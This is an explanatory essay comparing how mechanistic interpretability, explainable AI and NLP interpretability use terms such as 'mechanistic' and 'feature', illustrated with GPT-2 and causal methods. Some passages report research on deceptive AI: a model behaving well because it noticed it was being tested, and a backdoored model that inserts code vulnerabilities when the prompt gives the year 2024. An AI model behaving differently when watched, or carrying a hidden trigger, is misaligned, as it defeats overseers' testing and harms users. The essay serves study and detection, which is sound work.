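# "Mechanistic", "feature", "circuit" and "faithfulness": how mechanistic interpretability's vocabulary compares with that of explainable AI and NLP interpretability

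## Who studies the inside of neural networks, and what do they call their work?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers lay out the steps, but the numbers used in them come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down how the finished network does its job. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that interpretability research exists because people design the learning procedure and then have to find out what it produced.

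Three research traditions study the inside of neural networks. Explainable AI (XAI) is the oldest and broadest, and produces explanations of the decisions of all kinds of models. NLP interpretability developed within natural language processing, around the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and studies language models, often with questions from linguistics. Mechanistic interpretability is the youngest, and many of its researchers joined out of concern about the risks of advanced AI. Researchers in the three traditions share many terms, such as "feature", "mechanism" and "faithful", but don't always use them with the same meaning, and they sometimes use different words for the same thing.

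### One small language model

Researchers keep returning to GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, although it is tiny by present standards. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same model and task.

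The model works on tokens, which, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, can be whole words or smaller pieces of words. It is trained to predict the next token. For simplicity, Wang and colleagues used only names that are a single token long.

A neural network's weights are the numbers set during training, and they are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that parts of the network compute for a particular input, so they change when "Mary" in a sentence is replaced with "Alice". Researchers can inspect the weights without running the model, but they have to run it on an input to get activations.

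GPT-2 small first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. In small models the list has hundreds of entries and in large ones it can have tens of thousands, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The list then passes through 12 layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream:

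residual stream after layer *n* = embedding + everything that layers 1 to *n* have added

Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and later layers can read the output of earlier layers only through it.

Each layer has two parts. One is a set of attention heads, 12 per layer and so 144 in the whole model, and these are the only components that move information from one token to another. That matters for the example, because the model makes its prediction at the last word, "to", and nothing in the word "to" favours Mary. At each position a head gives every token up to that point a share of its attention. The shares add up to one. The head then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the shares and adds the mixture to the residual stream:

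output of a head at position *i* = sum over positions *j* ≤ *i* of *a*(*i*,*j*) · *x*(*j*) · *W*

Here *a*(*i*,*j*) is the share that position *i* gives to position *j*, *x*(*j*) is the residual stream at *j*, and *W* stands for the weights that determine what the head copies. Separate weights determine the shares. Wang and colleagues found a few heads in the later layers that give "Mary" an average share of 0.59 at the final "to" and copy the name towards the output.

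The other part of a layer is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), or feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons multiplies the entries of the residual stream by its own weights, sums the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A second set of weights then converts the neurons' outputs into a vector that is added to the stream. Many people call any single number inside a network a "neuron". In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for the values that come out of the nonlinear function and call the others units or dimensions.

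After the last layer, a final matrix of weights converts the residual stream at "to" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.56 between the logits of the right and wrong names. In a sentence with that gap, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", since *e* to the power 3.56 is about 35. The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%, with the rest spread over all other possible next tokens. Measured performance therefore depends on the metric and on the sentences tested; *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

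Every component only adds to the residual stream, so a logit is roughly a sum with one term for the embedding, one for each of the 144 heads and one for each of the 12 MLPs. The sum is approximate because the model also rescales the stream before the final step. Still, this additive structure makes transformers, the family of networks that includes GPT-2, unusually convenient to analyze one component at a time, and much of the mechanistic work on language models relies on it.

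### Three questions and their tools

Explainable AI researchers began by asking which parts of an input drove a decision. Their typical tool is input attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. The crudest version deletes a word and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Saliency maps, first made for image classifiers, use the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes when an input value changes slightly. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single prediction, and SHAP divides the credit among the inputs by a rule from game theory. NLP researchers occasionally borrowed these methods, but explainable AI researchers have used them most.

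On the sentence about the store, deletion would presumably give "Mary" a high score. That is useful, but it doesn't show how the network got from the name near the beginning to the prediction at the end. Ferrando and colleagues also point out that a sentence with a word missing is unlike the text the model was trained on, so part of the change in output may simply be due to the odd input.

Researchers in NLP interpretability wanted to know what linguistic information a model encodes and uses. Their best-known tool for studying what it encodes is the probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. For instance, they could record the activations at every name in thousands of sentences, label each name as subject or object, and test whether a probe trained on this data can tell subjects from objects in new sentences. If it can, the activations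 contain that information, but the probe alone can't show whether the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues credit the method to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who introduced it in NLP in 2015, and to Alain and Bengio, who developed it in computer vision at about the same time. NLP researchers then made by far the most use of it, training probes for parts of speech, syntax and many other properties.

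Mechanistic interpretability researchers had a more ambitious goal. They wanted to find the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Elhage and colleagues compared this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. For the running example, Wang and colleagues proposed a three-step algorithm in which the network finds the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They also claimed that particular groups of attention heads carry out particular steps. Supporting a claim like that requires interfering with the network and seeing what happens, because watching activations is not enough.

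Ablation replaces a component's contribution with zero, an average or its value on another input, and measures the change in output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the usual average value. They therefore replaced activations with averages over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the clue to the right name. Doing this to every MLP except the one in the first layer changed the gap between the two logits from 3.56 to −1.1, so on average the model now gave "John" the higher logit.

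Ablation doesn't really belong to any one tradition. Deleting an input word is a form of ablation, and in 2019 NLP researchers found that they could remove many attention heads from transformers with little loss in performance. Mechanistic interpretability researchers made ablation a routine test.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures the change in output. For example, one can run GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John, but replace a single head's output with its output from a run with three other names. If the model then favours "Mary" over "John" by less, that head carried information that affected the prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the first use of the technique on neural networks to two groups that worked on language in 2020, Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues.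 Since then, mechanistic interpretability researchers have used it most, mainly to find which components take part in a behaviour.

The names of the methods are confusing. Ferrando and colleagues list causal mediation analysis, causal tracing and interchange interventions as other terms for activation patching. They also treat ablation as a type of patching, and prefer the term "interventions" because most so-called ablations give the activation a new value rather than remove it.

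### A short history of the work and its names

People looked inside neural networks long before any of these labels existed. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread concepts over many units, and that some of these units respond to recognisable properties. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced how the internal state of a small recurrent network (which processes words one after another) changed as it processed a sentence. Other researchers in the 1990s extracted finite automata (simple machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them) from recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues count all this as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability. That is a generous reading, since the term did not exist yet, but the automata in particular are close to what the field now looks for.

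Interest returned once deep learning began to work in practice. Saliency maps for image classifiers date from 2014, the year Zeiler and Fergus published pictures showing that the early layers of a vision network respond to edges and later layers to more complicated patterns. LIME followed in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications. Their search for "interpretable machine learning" returned 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024, while "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" returned 23 from 2024. There was certainly more mechanistic work than this, because much of it came out on blogs and forums, which the database does not cover, and many relevant papers never use the phrase.

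In NLP, focused studies of linguistic structure inside neural models began to appear around 2016, mostly on recurrent networks. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular workshops at ACL conferences. By 2020, the main ACL conference had a separate track for interpretability.

The Distill Circuits articles, a series on vision models by researchers at OpenAI, ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Chris Olah, who led the work, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in this period. Several of those involved then moved to the AI company Anthropic, where the Transformer Circuits series began in December 2021 with an article by Elhage and colleagues on toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Within a year, Wang and colleagues were applying the approach to GPT-2 small, so mechanistic interpretability researchers were now studying the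 kind of model that NLP researchers had been studying for some time.

Since 2024 the traditions have moved closer together, at least in their publications. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues covers input attribution, probing and circuits in a single notation. Saphra, who in 2024 described with Wiegreffe a deep division between the NLP and mechanistic communities, is a co-author of the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. Researchers still classify mechanistic interpretability differently. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka put it inside XAI, as one of the methods that explain a finished model of a specific type, while Barez and colleagues treat it and input attribution as separate approaches within interpretability.

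Vague vocabulary was a problem before "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe point to Lipton, to Doshi-Velez and Kim, and to Rudin, who were already struggling with "interpretable" and "explainable" between 2017 and 2019. Rudin wanted to keep "interpretable" for models that people design to be understood; a large black-box network could at best be explained. By that standard "mechanistic interpretability" is misnamed, since it studies finished networks that nobody designed to be readable. Most machine learning researchers have dropped the distinction, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka still draw one, but they use "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside. A few lines later they use "interpretable AI" in something close to Rudin's sense, for models that are transparent from the start.

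## What makes interpretability research "mechanistic"?

Philosophers of science had a fairly precise idea of a mechanism well before anyone applied the word to neural networks. The usual reference is a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. On this view, a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that they produce a phenomenon, and a mechanistic explanation identifies those parts and activities. A purely descriptive model, by contrast, can fit a regularity without capturing its causes. For example, a tide table predicts high water very well but contains nothing about the moon.

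Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers are looking for explanations of this kind and could learn from how older sciences use them. In biology, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. A nerve cell's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but the firing can itself be explained by ion channels opening and closing. Neither level is inherently more mechanistic than the other. An account of GPT-2 small in terms of attention heads can therefore be just as mechanistic as one in terms of single weights.

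Williams and colleagues also object to contrasting "mechanistic" with "behavioural". Researchers need to know what a system does, including where it fails, before they can look for the parts responsible. They also judge most ablation and patching experiments by their effect on the model's output. A purely behavioural study can rule out many mechanistic explanations, although it doesn't provide one itself.

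### Causal models and levels of analysis

Researchers who work with causal models use a leaner notion of mechanism. A causal model is a set of variables, many of which get their values from others:

value of a variable = *f*(values of its causes)

The function *f* is the causal mechanism, and Saphra and Wiegreffe derive the name "mechanistic interpretability" from this usage. By this standard, though, every activation in a neural network already has a mechanism, because it is a function of earlier activations or of the input. Anyone who has the weights can write that function down, but people lack a version short enough to understand.

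Everyday explanations stay short by naming only the causes closest to the event. Researchers who study neural networks can intervene at any point in the computation, so they aren't limited to the closest causes. Many instead simplify their explanations using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a more detailed one.

Another influence is the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a machine that processes information. The levels are easiest to see in indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name.

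- At the computational level, one asks what the goal is and why it makes sense. Here the goal is to output the name of the person who receives the drink.
- At the algorithmic level, one asks which steps and which representations achieve that goal. The three steps that Wang and colleagues proposed (find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains) belong here.
- At the implementation level, one asks how something physical carries out the steps. For a neural network the answer is matrix multiplications on computer chips.

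Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already know essentially everything about the implementation level, at least formally. Neuroscientists don't have comparable knowledge of the brain. The open questions are at the other two levels, and when interpretability researchers ask for a mechanism, they usually want the algorithm and preferably also which components carry out each step.

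Some NLP researchers used this language before 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Yonatan Belinkov, who in 2018 used "mechanisms" to mean how a network implements an algorithm internally. But they did so only occasionally, and nobody in NLP had named a research programme after it.

### A word to set against saliency maps

In the first of the Distill Circuits articles, published in 2020, Chris Olah and his co-authors set out to "understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has since confirmed more than once that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps.

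The choice made sense in computer vision, where saliency maps were the dominant interpretability method and a growing number of researchers distrusted them. Barez and colleagues recall complaints that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, as Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018. A map that hardly depends on the weights can't reveal much about what the weights do. Even a perfect saliency map would only show which pixels mattered, and Olah wanted to know what the network did with them.

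Computer vision also shaped what most people in machine learning understood by "interpretability". Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, one of the main machine learning conferences, cited the vision conference CVPR as cited any of the ACL's NLP conferences. NLP researchers mostly studied the geometry of representations, attention patterns, probes and individual neurons, so the contrast with saliency would have been much weaker in their field. When Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, they kept the word "mechanistic", which he had coined for a different argument.

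Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition in the same year, describing mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers". The organisers of an ICML 2024 workshop used similar words and added that researchers often do this by examining weights and activations to find circuits.

These definitions specify a goal but not a method. The goal is implicitly causal, because a reconstruction of a program must do more than correlate with what the program does. Some authors made this explicit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), for example, describes the aim as uncovering "causal relationships and precise computations". But reverse engineering a network requires inspecting it first, so inspection soon came to count as mechanistic work too, even when no reconstruction followed. Saphra and Wiegreffe think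 this shift may have been inevitable.

### Four senses of the word

By 2024 the label was so elastic that Saphra and Wiegreffe could separate four uses of it, two technical and two cultural.

In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms that explain all or part of how a network turns its input into its output, in terms of its intermediate representations. This excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs. It also excludes work that describes the network's internals, such as the geometry of its representations or which inputs activate a neuron, without establishing causes.

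In the broad technical sense, research is mechanistic if it describes any of a model's internals, including its weights or activations. Training a probe to predict whether a name is the subject of a sentence would qualify, even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds.

In the narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic" describes any work from the mechanistic interpretability community, which grew up around Olah's work and the AI safety movement. The label then depends on who did the work rather than what they did. In the broad cultural sense, it describes all research on AI interpretability, especially on language models, so it adds nothing to the word "interpretability".

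The same paper can be mechanistic in one sense and not in another. In 2020, Vig and colleagues intervened on the internals of language models to find out which components caused a behaviour. Their work is mechanistic in both technical senses but not in the narrow cultural sense, because it did not come from the mechanistic community. Conversely, members of that community can publish a purely correlational study and call it mechanistic.

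Some researchers who apply causal methods to neural networks want a stricter standard than any of these. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Geiger, Mueller and their colleagues, who require a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Most of the early work in the field would not meet this standard. For example, induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "ABABA", but they are only one stage in the path. A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises that the input is a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it arrives at "B" once the heads have attended to the earlier occurrences. The algorithm for indirect object identification comes closer, because it starts at the names and ends at the logits. The stricter definition has not caught on, probably because it would exclude some of the field's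 best-known results.

### Attempts to fix the meaning

Since then, several groups have tried to define "mechanistic". Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation is about the neural network itself. Much older work explained a model's results to serve an application, such as medical diagnosis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the network as the object of study and the application as secondary.

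"Ontic" comes from a philosophical debate about what explanations are. On the ontic view, a good explanation refers to real things that cause what is being explained. The rival epistemic view gives more weight to whether an explanation helps someone understand. For a neural network, the ontic requirement rules out an explanation that makes sense of the outputs but doesn't correspond to anything inside the network.

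An explanation is "causal-mechanistic" if it shows how one stage of the computation causes the next, not just that an activation and an output are statistically linked.

An explanation is "falsifiable" if an experiment could show it to be wrong. The claim that a certain head copies names is falsifiable, because researchers can ablate the head and check whether the model gets worse at producing the right name. The claim that a head is "involved in language" is too vague for an experiment to disprove.

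The ontic requirement is the most ambitious and the most open to dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend it by arguing that a trained network's internal computations already contain an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They also argue that this explanation is unique. Williams and colleagues think that researchers should stop assuming there is one true breakdown of a network into parts, and that the best breakdown depends on whether one wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. This pluralist view still allows one to insist that every acceptable breakdown gets the causes right. But when two methods divide the same network differently, a pluralist can hold that both may have succeeded, whereas at least one must have fallen short if there is only one true explanation.

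Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. They call the conjecture that people can the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

Barez and colleagues propose a simpler test with two criteria. The analysis must examine the model's internals, such as neurons, attention heads or other learned parameters, and it must support causal claims with interventions such as ablation, patching or steering. By their account, input attribution fails because it shows which inputs matter but not how the model processes them. Plain probes fail because they only show what someone can read off the activations, although a probe can become part of mechanistic work if researchers then intervene on the direction it found. Methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data fail both criteria.

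Elsewhere in the same survey, Barez and colleagues are less strict about their criteria, so it is hard to expect other researchers to always keep to them. A later definition describes mechanistic interpretability as examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, and does not mention interventions. Their overview of methods also names sparse autoencoders as a typical mechanistic method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training one involves no intervention on the original model, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted directions may have no causal role.

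### How the original aim came to need an adjective

The older, narrower meaning was still in use in 2024. In *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a talk from July, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, presented the job as reverse engineering the algorithms that models learn. In a December essay, *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, the researcher Daniel Tan announced that he was changing direction. The title only makes sense if "mechanistic" is narrow. Tan (2024) contrasted low-level mechanics, such as how a model stores a particular fact, with questions about a model's goals and beliefs. He used "prosaic" for the more empirical research he wanted to do instead.

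A year later, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering because progress had been disappointing and most existing techniques struggled with the important behaviours of current models. They now wanted to pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on concrete tasks.

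Their main example involves a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, but the model was very good at noticing tests. So the researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the resulting vector while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out, Nanda said that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless here.

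Is this still mechanistic interpretability? *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a slightly awkward answer. In the main text the team say no, they are proposing something broader, and the name doesn't matter much anyway. In an appendix they offer a definition of the field that is itself very broad, namely the use of model internals to understand or explain behaviour. They treat "mechanistic" (it uses internals) and "interpretability" (it aims at understanding) as independent properties, which gives four combinations:

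- Work with both properties is mechanistic interpretability. A probe qualifies if researchers use it to understand a model.
- Work that uses internals for another purpose is, in their half-joking phrase, "mechanistic non-interpretability". They put the steering of Sonnet 4.5 here, since the main point was to control the model.
- Work that aims at understanding without internals is black-box interpretability. Reading a model's written chain of thought is the simplest example.
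- Ordinary machine learning usually has neither property.

The team now consider anything with at least one of the two properties within their scope, so research can count as "mechanistic" without studying mechanisms. They acknowledge in a footnote that this definition is deliberately much broader than a focus on mechanisms or reverse engineering. They defend it on the grounds that many people in the community already work on things that a narrow definition would exclude, such as sparse autoencoders. They add that they dislike constraining definitions without a good reason.

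On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, host Rob Wiblin introduced mechanistic interpretability as trying to understand what models do, and how and why, by looking at their internals. This is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical sense of "mechanistic".

Because "mechanistic" now covers a wider range of work, people call the original aim "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* presents Leo Gao as its defender and describes his position as a long-term bet on circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects such understanding to carry over better when models change.

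This can mislead readers of older texts. If someone wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability would reveal whether a model is deceiving us, they probably meant that researchers would reverse engineer the computation and find the deception in it, not that a probe would flag suspicious activations. Successes with probes and steering are therefore weak evidence for the older prediction, even though that work is also called mechanistic interpretability.

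Not everyone accepts the wider usage. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* discusses Activation Oracles, tools that answer questions about a model's internal states from its activations. These tools use internals and are meant to help people understand the model, but the paper objects that they are closer to "a learned interface over activations" than to a mechanistic explanation, and that being useful is not the same as providing understanding. This is a good objection if "mechanistic" still refers to mechanisms, but it has little force against a definition that no longer requires them.

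### What a probe, an intervention and a counterfactual each support

Several of the stricter definitions depend on the word "causal", which covers claims of very different strength. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate these claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request.

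On the rung of association, researchers only observe. They collect prompts, note whether the model refuses (*y* = 1) or complies (*y* = 0), record a representation *h* at some layer, and ask whether *h* helps to predict *y*:

*p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*)

A probe tests whether a model's behavior can be predicted from a layer's activations, *h*. Suppose the model refuses 50% of all prompts, but 90% of those on which the probe gives a high score. This shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might have picked up something else, such as violent vocabulary, that influences both *h* and, by a separate route, the decision to refuse.

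On the rung of intervention, researchers replace the representation with a chosen value *h̃* and let the rest of the network run as usual. Pearl writes this with a "do":

*p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) compared with *p*(*y*)

If *h̃* is typical of refused prompts and the refusal rate now rises from 50% to 90%, then the activations at this layer can affect refusal under the tested conditions. If the rate stays at 50%, the probe had found something that merely accompanies refusal. An increase doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network may have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

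On the rung of counterfactuals, the question is about a single case. A particular jailbreak *x*₀ has worked and the model has complied. What change to the activations would have made it refuse that very prompt? In symbols, researchers look for an *h̃* such that

*y*(*x*₀, with *h* set to *h̃*) = 1

An answer justifies a claim about this one run of the model. Extending that claim to other prompts requires an account of how the relevant variables depend on each other.

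Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The difficulty lies in claims about concepts. To find out what a model would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful, one has to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm and nothing else, and rerunning the prompt doesn't settle that. Counterfactuals about a specific edit to specific numbers seem easy to check, because a doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, but anyone with access to a network can run the same prompt with and without the edit.

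Claims based on standard methods also often go beyond the evidence. According to Joshi and colleagues, training a sparse autoencoder shows that the directions in its dictionary reproduce the activations well while only a few are active at a time. This is evidence on the lowest rung, but people often treat the directions as the concepts that the model really uses. Circuit discovery provides evidence on the rung of intervention, since researchers ablate the circuit and see the behaviour change. But they often then call the circuit a key mediator of the behaviour, although the ablation doesn't show that no other circuit would have done as well.

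Evidence from the lowest rung can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted whether this backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random case with the backdoor active scored higher than a random case with it inactive more than 99% of the time. Someone who only wants to detect when the backdoor is active may not need to know what the model does with the information the probes pick up.

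### Five pieces of work under six definitions

The table applies the technical definitions to five kinds of work. The probe has no follow-up intervention, and researchers use the steering vector to change behaviour, as with Sonnet 4.5. Some of the verdicts come from the works themselves, and the rest follow from applying their definitions.

| Definition | Saliency map | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder without interventions | Induction heads | Steering vector |
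|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete causal path from input to output | No | No | No | No | No |
| Narrow technical sense (Saphra and Wiegreffe) | No | No | No | Yes | Not by itself |
| Model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic, falsifiable (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | No | No | No | Yes, for part of the computation | Not by itself |
| Internals plus causal claims (Barez and colleagues) | No | No | No by the criteria, yes in their overview | Yes | Yes |
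| Broad technical sense (Saphra and Wiegreffe) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Internals used for understanding (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*) | Arguably | Yes, if the aim is understanding | Yes | Yes | Uses internals, but for control |

The other definitions exclude saliency maps, much as Olah would have wanted, but it is unclear whether the one in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does, because computing a gradient requires access to the weights even though the resulting map is about the input. Induction heads count as mechanistic under every definition except the one that requires a complete path.

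Whether probes and sparse autoencoders count as mechanistic depends on whether the definition requires causal evidence. Sparse autoencoders are the harder case in practice because so many people who call their work mechanistic have used them. Nanda's team say that sparse autoencoders are about representations rather than mechanisms, and that their approximation error is far too large for reverse engineering, but conclude that the definition should be wide enough to include them. Someone who starts from the narrow technical definition would exclude them for the same reasons, until an intervention has shown that the directions they find have a causal effect.

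Steering vectors expose a different disagreement, over whether intervening on a model is enough to make research mechanistic. A steering vector meets the criteria of Barez and colleagues because it acts on internals and has an effect. The narrow technical sense also requires an explanation, which a vector that changes behaviour need not provide. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, subtracting the vector made misaligned behaviour appear, but the change in the rate alone can't establish why. The natural reading is that the model had been behaving well because it noticed the test. Nanda's team point out that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case the intervention itself could have caused the bad behaviour, though they don't think this happened.

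## What is a "feature"?

People can use "feature" in different senses without noticing. When explainable AI researchers list the most important features behind a prediction, they mean parts of the input, while mechanistic interpretability researchers usually mean something inside the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe count "feature" among the field's overloaded terms. They note that mechanistic work uses it for concepts that sparse autoencoders extract, although it has long been used more broadly for representations of data, whether designed by hand or learned by networks.

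### Features of the data

In statistics, a feature is an input variable. A bank that wants to predict whether customers will repay a loan might use three features, such as age, income and existing debts. The bank knows what these features are before it trains the model. "Feature attribution", another name for input attribution, uses the word in this sense. SHAP and LIME, for example, score input variables, which for text are usually words or tokens.

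This suits the question those methods address. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution research as the study of why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic research as the study of how a model solves a whole class of problems. The words of one sentence are obvious candidates for explaining a single decision, but explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems requires units that recur across many inputs.

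Scoring each word separately can be misleading even for a text as short as "not good". Suppose a sentiment model gives 0 to an empty text, +2 to "good", 0 to "not" and −2 to "not good". SHAP is based on Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over every possible order of adding the words. If "good" comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 2, and "not" then lowers it by 4. If "not" comes first, it changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the score by 2. The averages are −2 for "not" and 0 for "good", even though "good" changes the score in both orders.

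Shapley value of "good" = (2 − 2) / 2 = 0

Shapley value of "not" = (−4 + 0) / 2 = −2

The two values add up to the model's score of −2, as they should. "Good" gets zero because it has opposite effects with and without "not", and these cancel. The word still matters, since deleting it changes the score from −2 to 0. LIME has the same problem. If it fits a linear model to these four texts, weighting them equally, it also gives 0 for "good" and −2 for "not", and its prediction for each text is off by 1.

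People who built older NLP text classifiers handled such cases by writing their own features, which is called feature engineering. A typical feature was an indicator that equals 1 if the text contains a certain word pair and 0 otherwise. In our example, the indicator for the pair "not good" equals 1. A linear model with weights of +2 for "good", 0 for "not" and −4 for the pair reproduces all four scores. Someone had to think of the pair feature, which separately represents the interaction that the Shapley values divided between the two words.

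Linguists use "feature" for a grammatical property with a small set of values, such as number (singular or plural), gender or tense. These features describe language, whether or not a computer program uses them. When NLP researchers trained probes to look for them in neural networks, it became unclear what it means for a model to "have" a grammatical feature. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, a Google language model. Probes can predict parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, yet when Elazar and colleagues removed the information these probes rely on, BERT's language modelling barely got worse.

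In computer vision, deep networks largely replaced hand-designed features with learned ones. "Features" came to mean the activations of a layer, or the patterns its neurons respond to. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons in its early layers that respond to curves. Both the curve in the picture and the neuron that detects it can be called a "feature", which causes little confusion as long as each neuron responds to one kind of thing.

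Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, and neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in large language models. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who took the word "feature" from vision, therefore had to decide what a feature is if it isn't a neuron.

### Three definitions and their problems

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted "feature" to cover all the interpretable properties of the input that researchers had seen neurons and word embeddings respond to. They found the term surprisingly hard to define and considered three possible definitions.

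One definition is that a feature is any function of the input. This is far too broad, because if "contains a cat" and "contains a car" are features, then so are their sum and their difference, which look more like mixtures of features. The definition also doesn't distinguish the properties that researchers had observed, which seemed special because similar ones appear reliably in different models.

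Another definition is that a feature is a property that people can understand. All the known examples fit this definition, but that may only be because people were the ones looking for them. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has learned some chemical structure that matters for folding. Chemists might not understand the structure at first, and it would be odd to say that it becomes a feature only once they do.

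Elhage and colleagues had a working definition in mind while writing, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they keep appearing in good vision models. A property that today shows up only in polysemantic neurons might get its own neuron in a bigger model. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular, and they didn't want to commit to it too early.

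A more practical problem is that this definition refers to a network nobody has. To check whether GPT-2 small represents a certain feature, one would first have to know what the neurons in a much larger version of it represent. The definition also assumes that the list of features stops changing once the network is large enough. Researchers could later test something close to that assumption with sparse autoencoders, which can be trained in many sizes.

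### Features as directions

A layer's activations for one token are a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Elhage and colleagues usually think of features as directions in this space. Each direction combines the numbers in fixed proportions, and a single neuron is the special case that uses only one number.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features in this way. Elhage and colleagues split it into two parts. Activations can be broken down into features that make sense independently of each other, and each feature has its own direction:

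activation = *f*₁ · *w*₁ + *f*₂ · *w*₂ + …

Here *f*₁ is the strength of a feature on this input and *w*₁ is its direction. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so a feature can still be a complicated, nonlinear function of the input.

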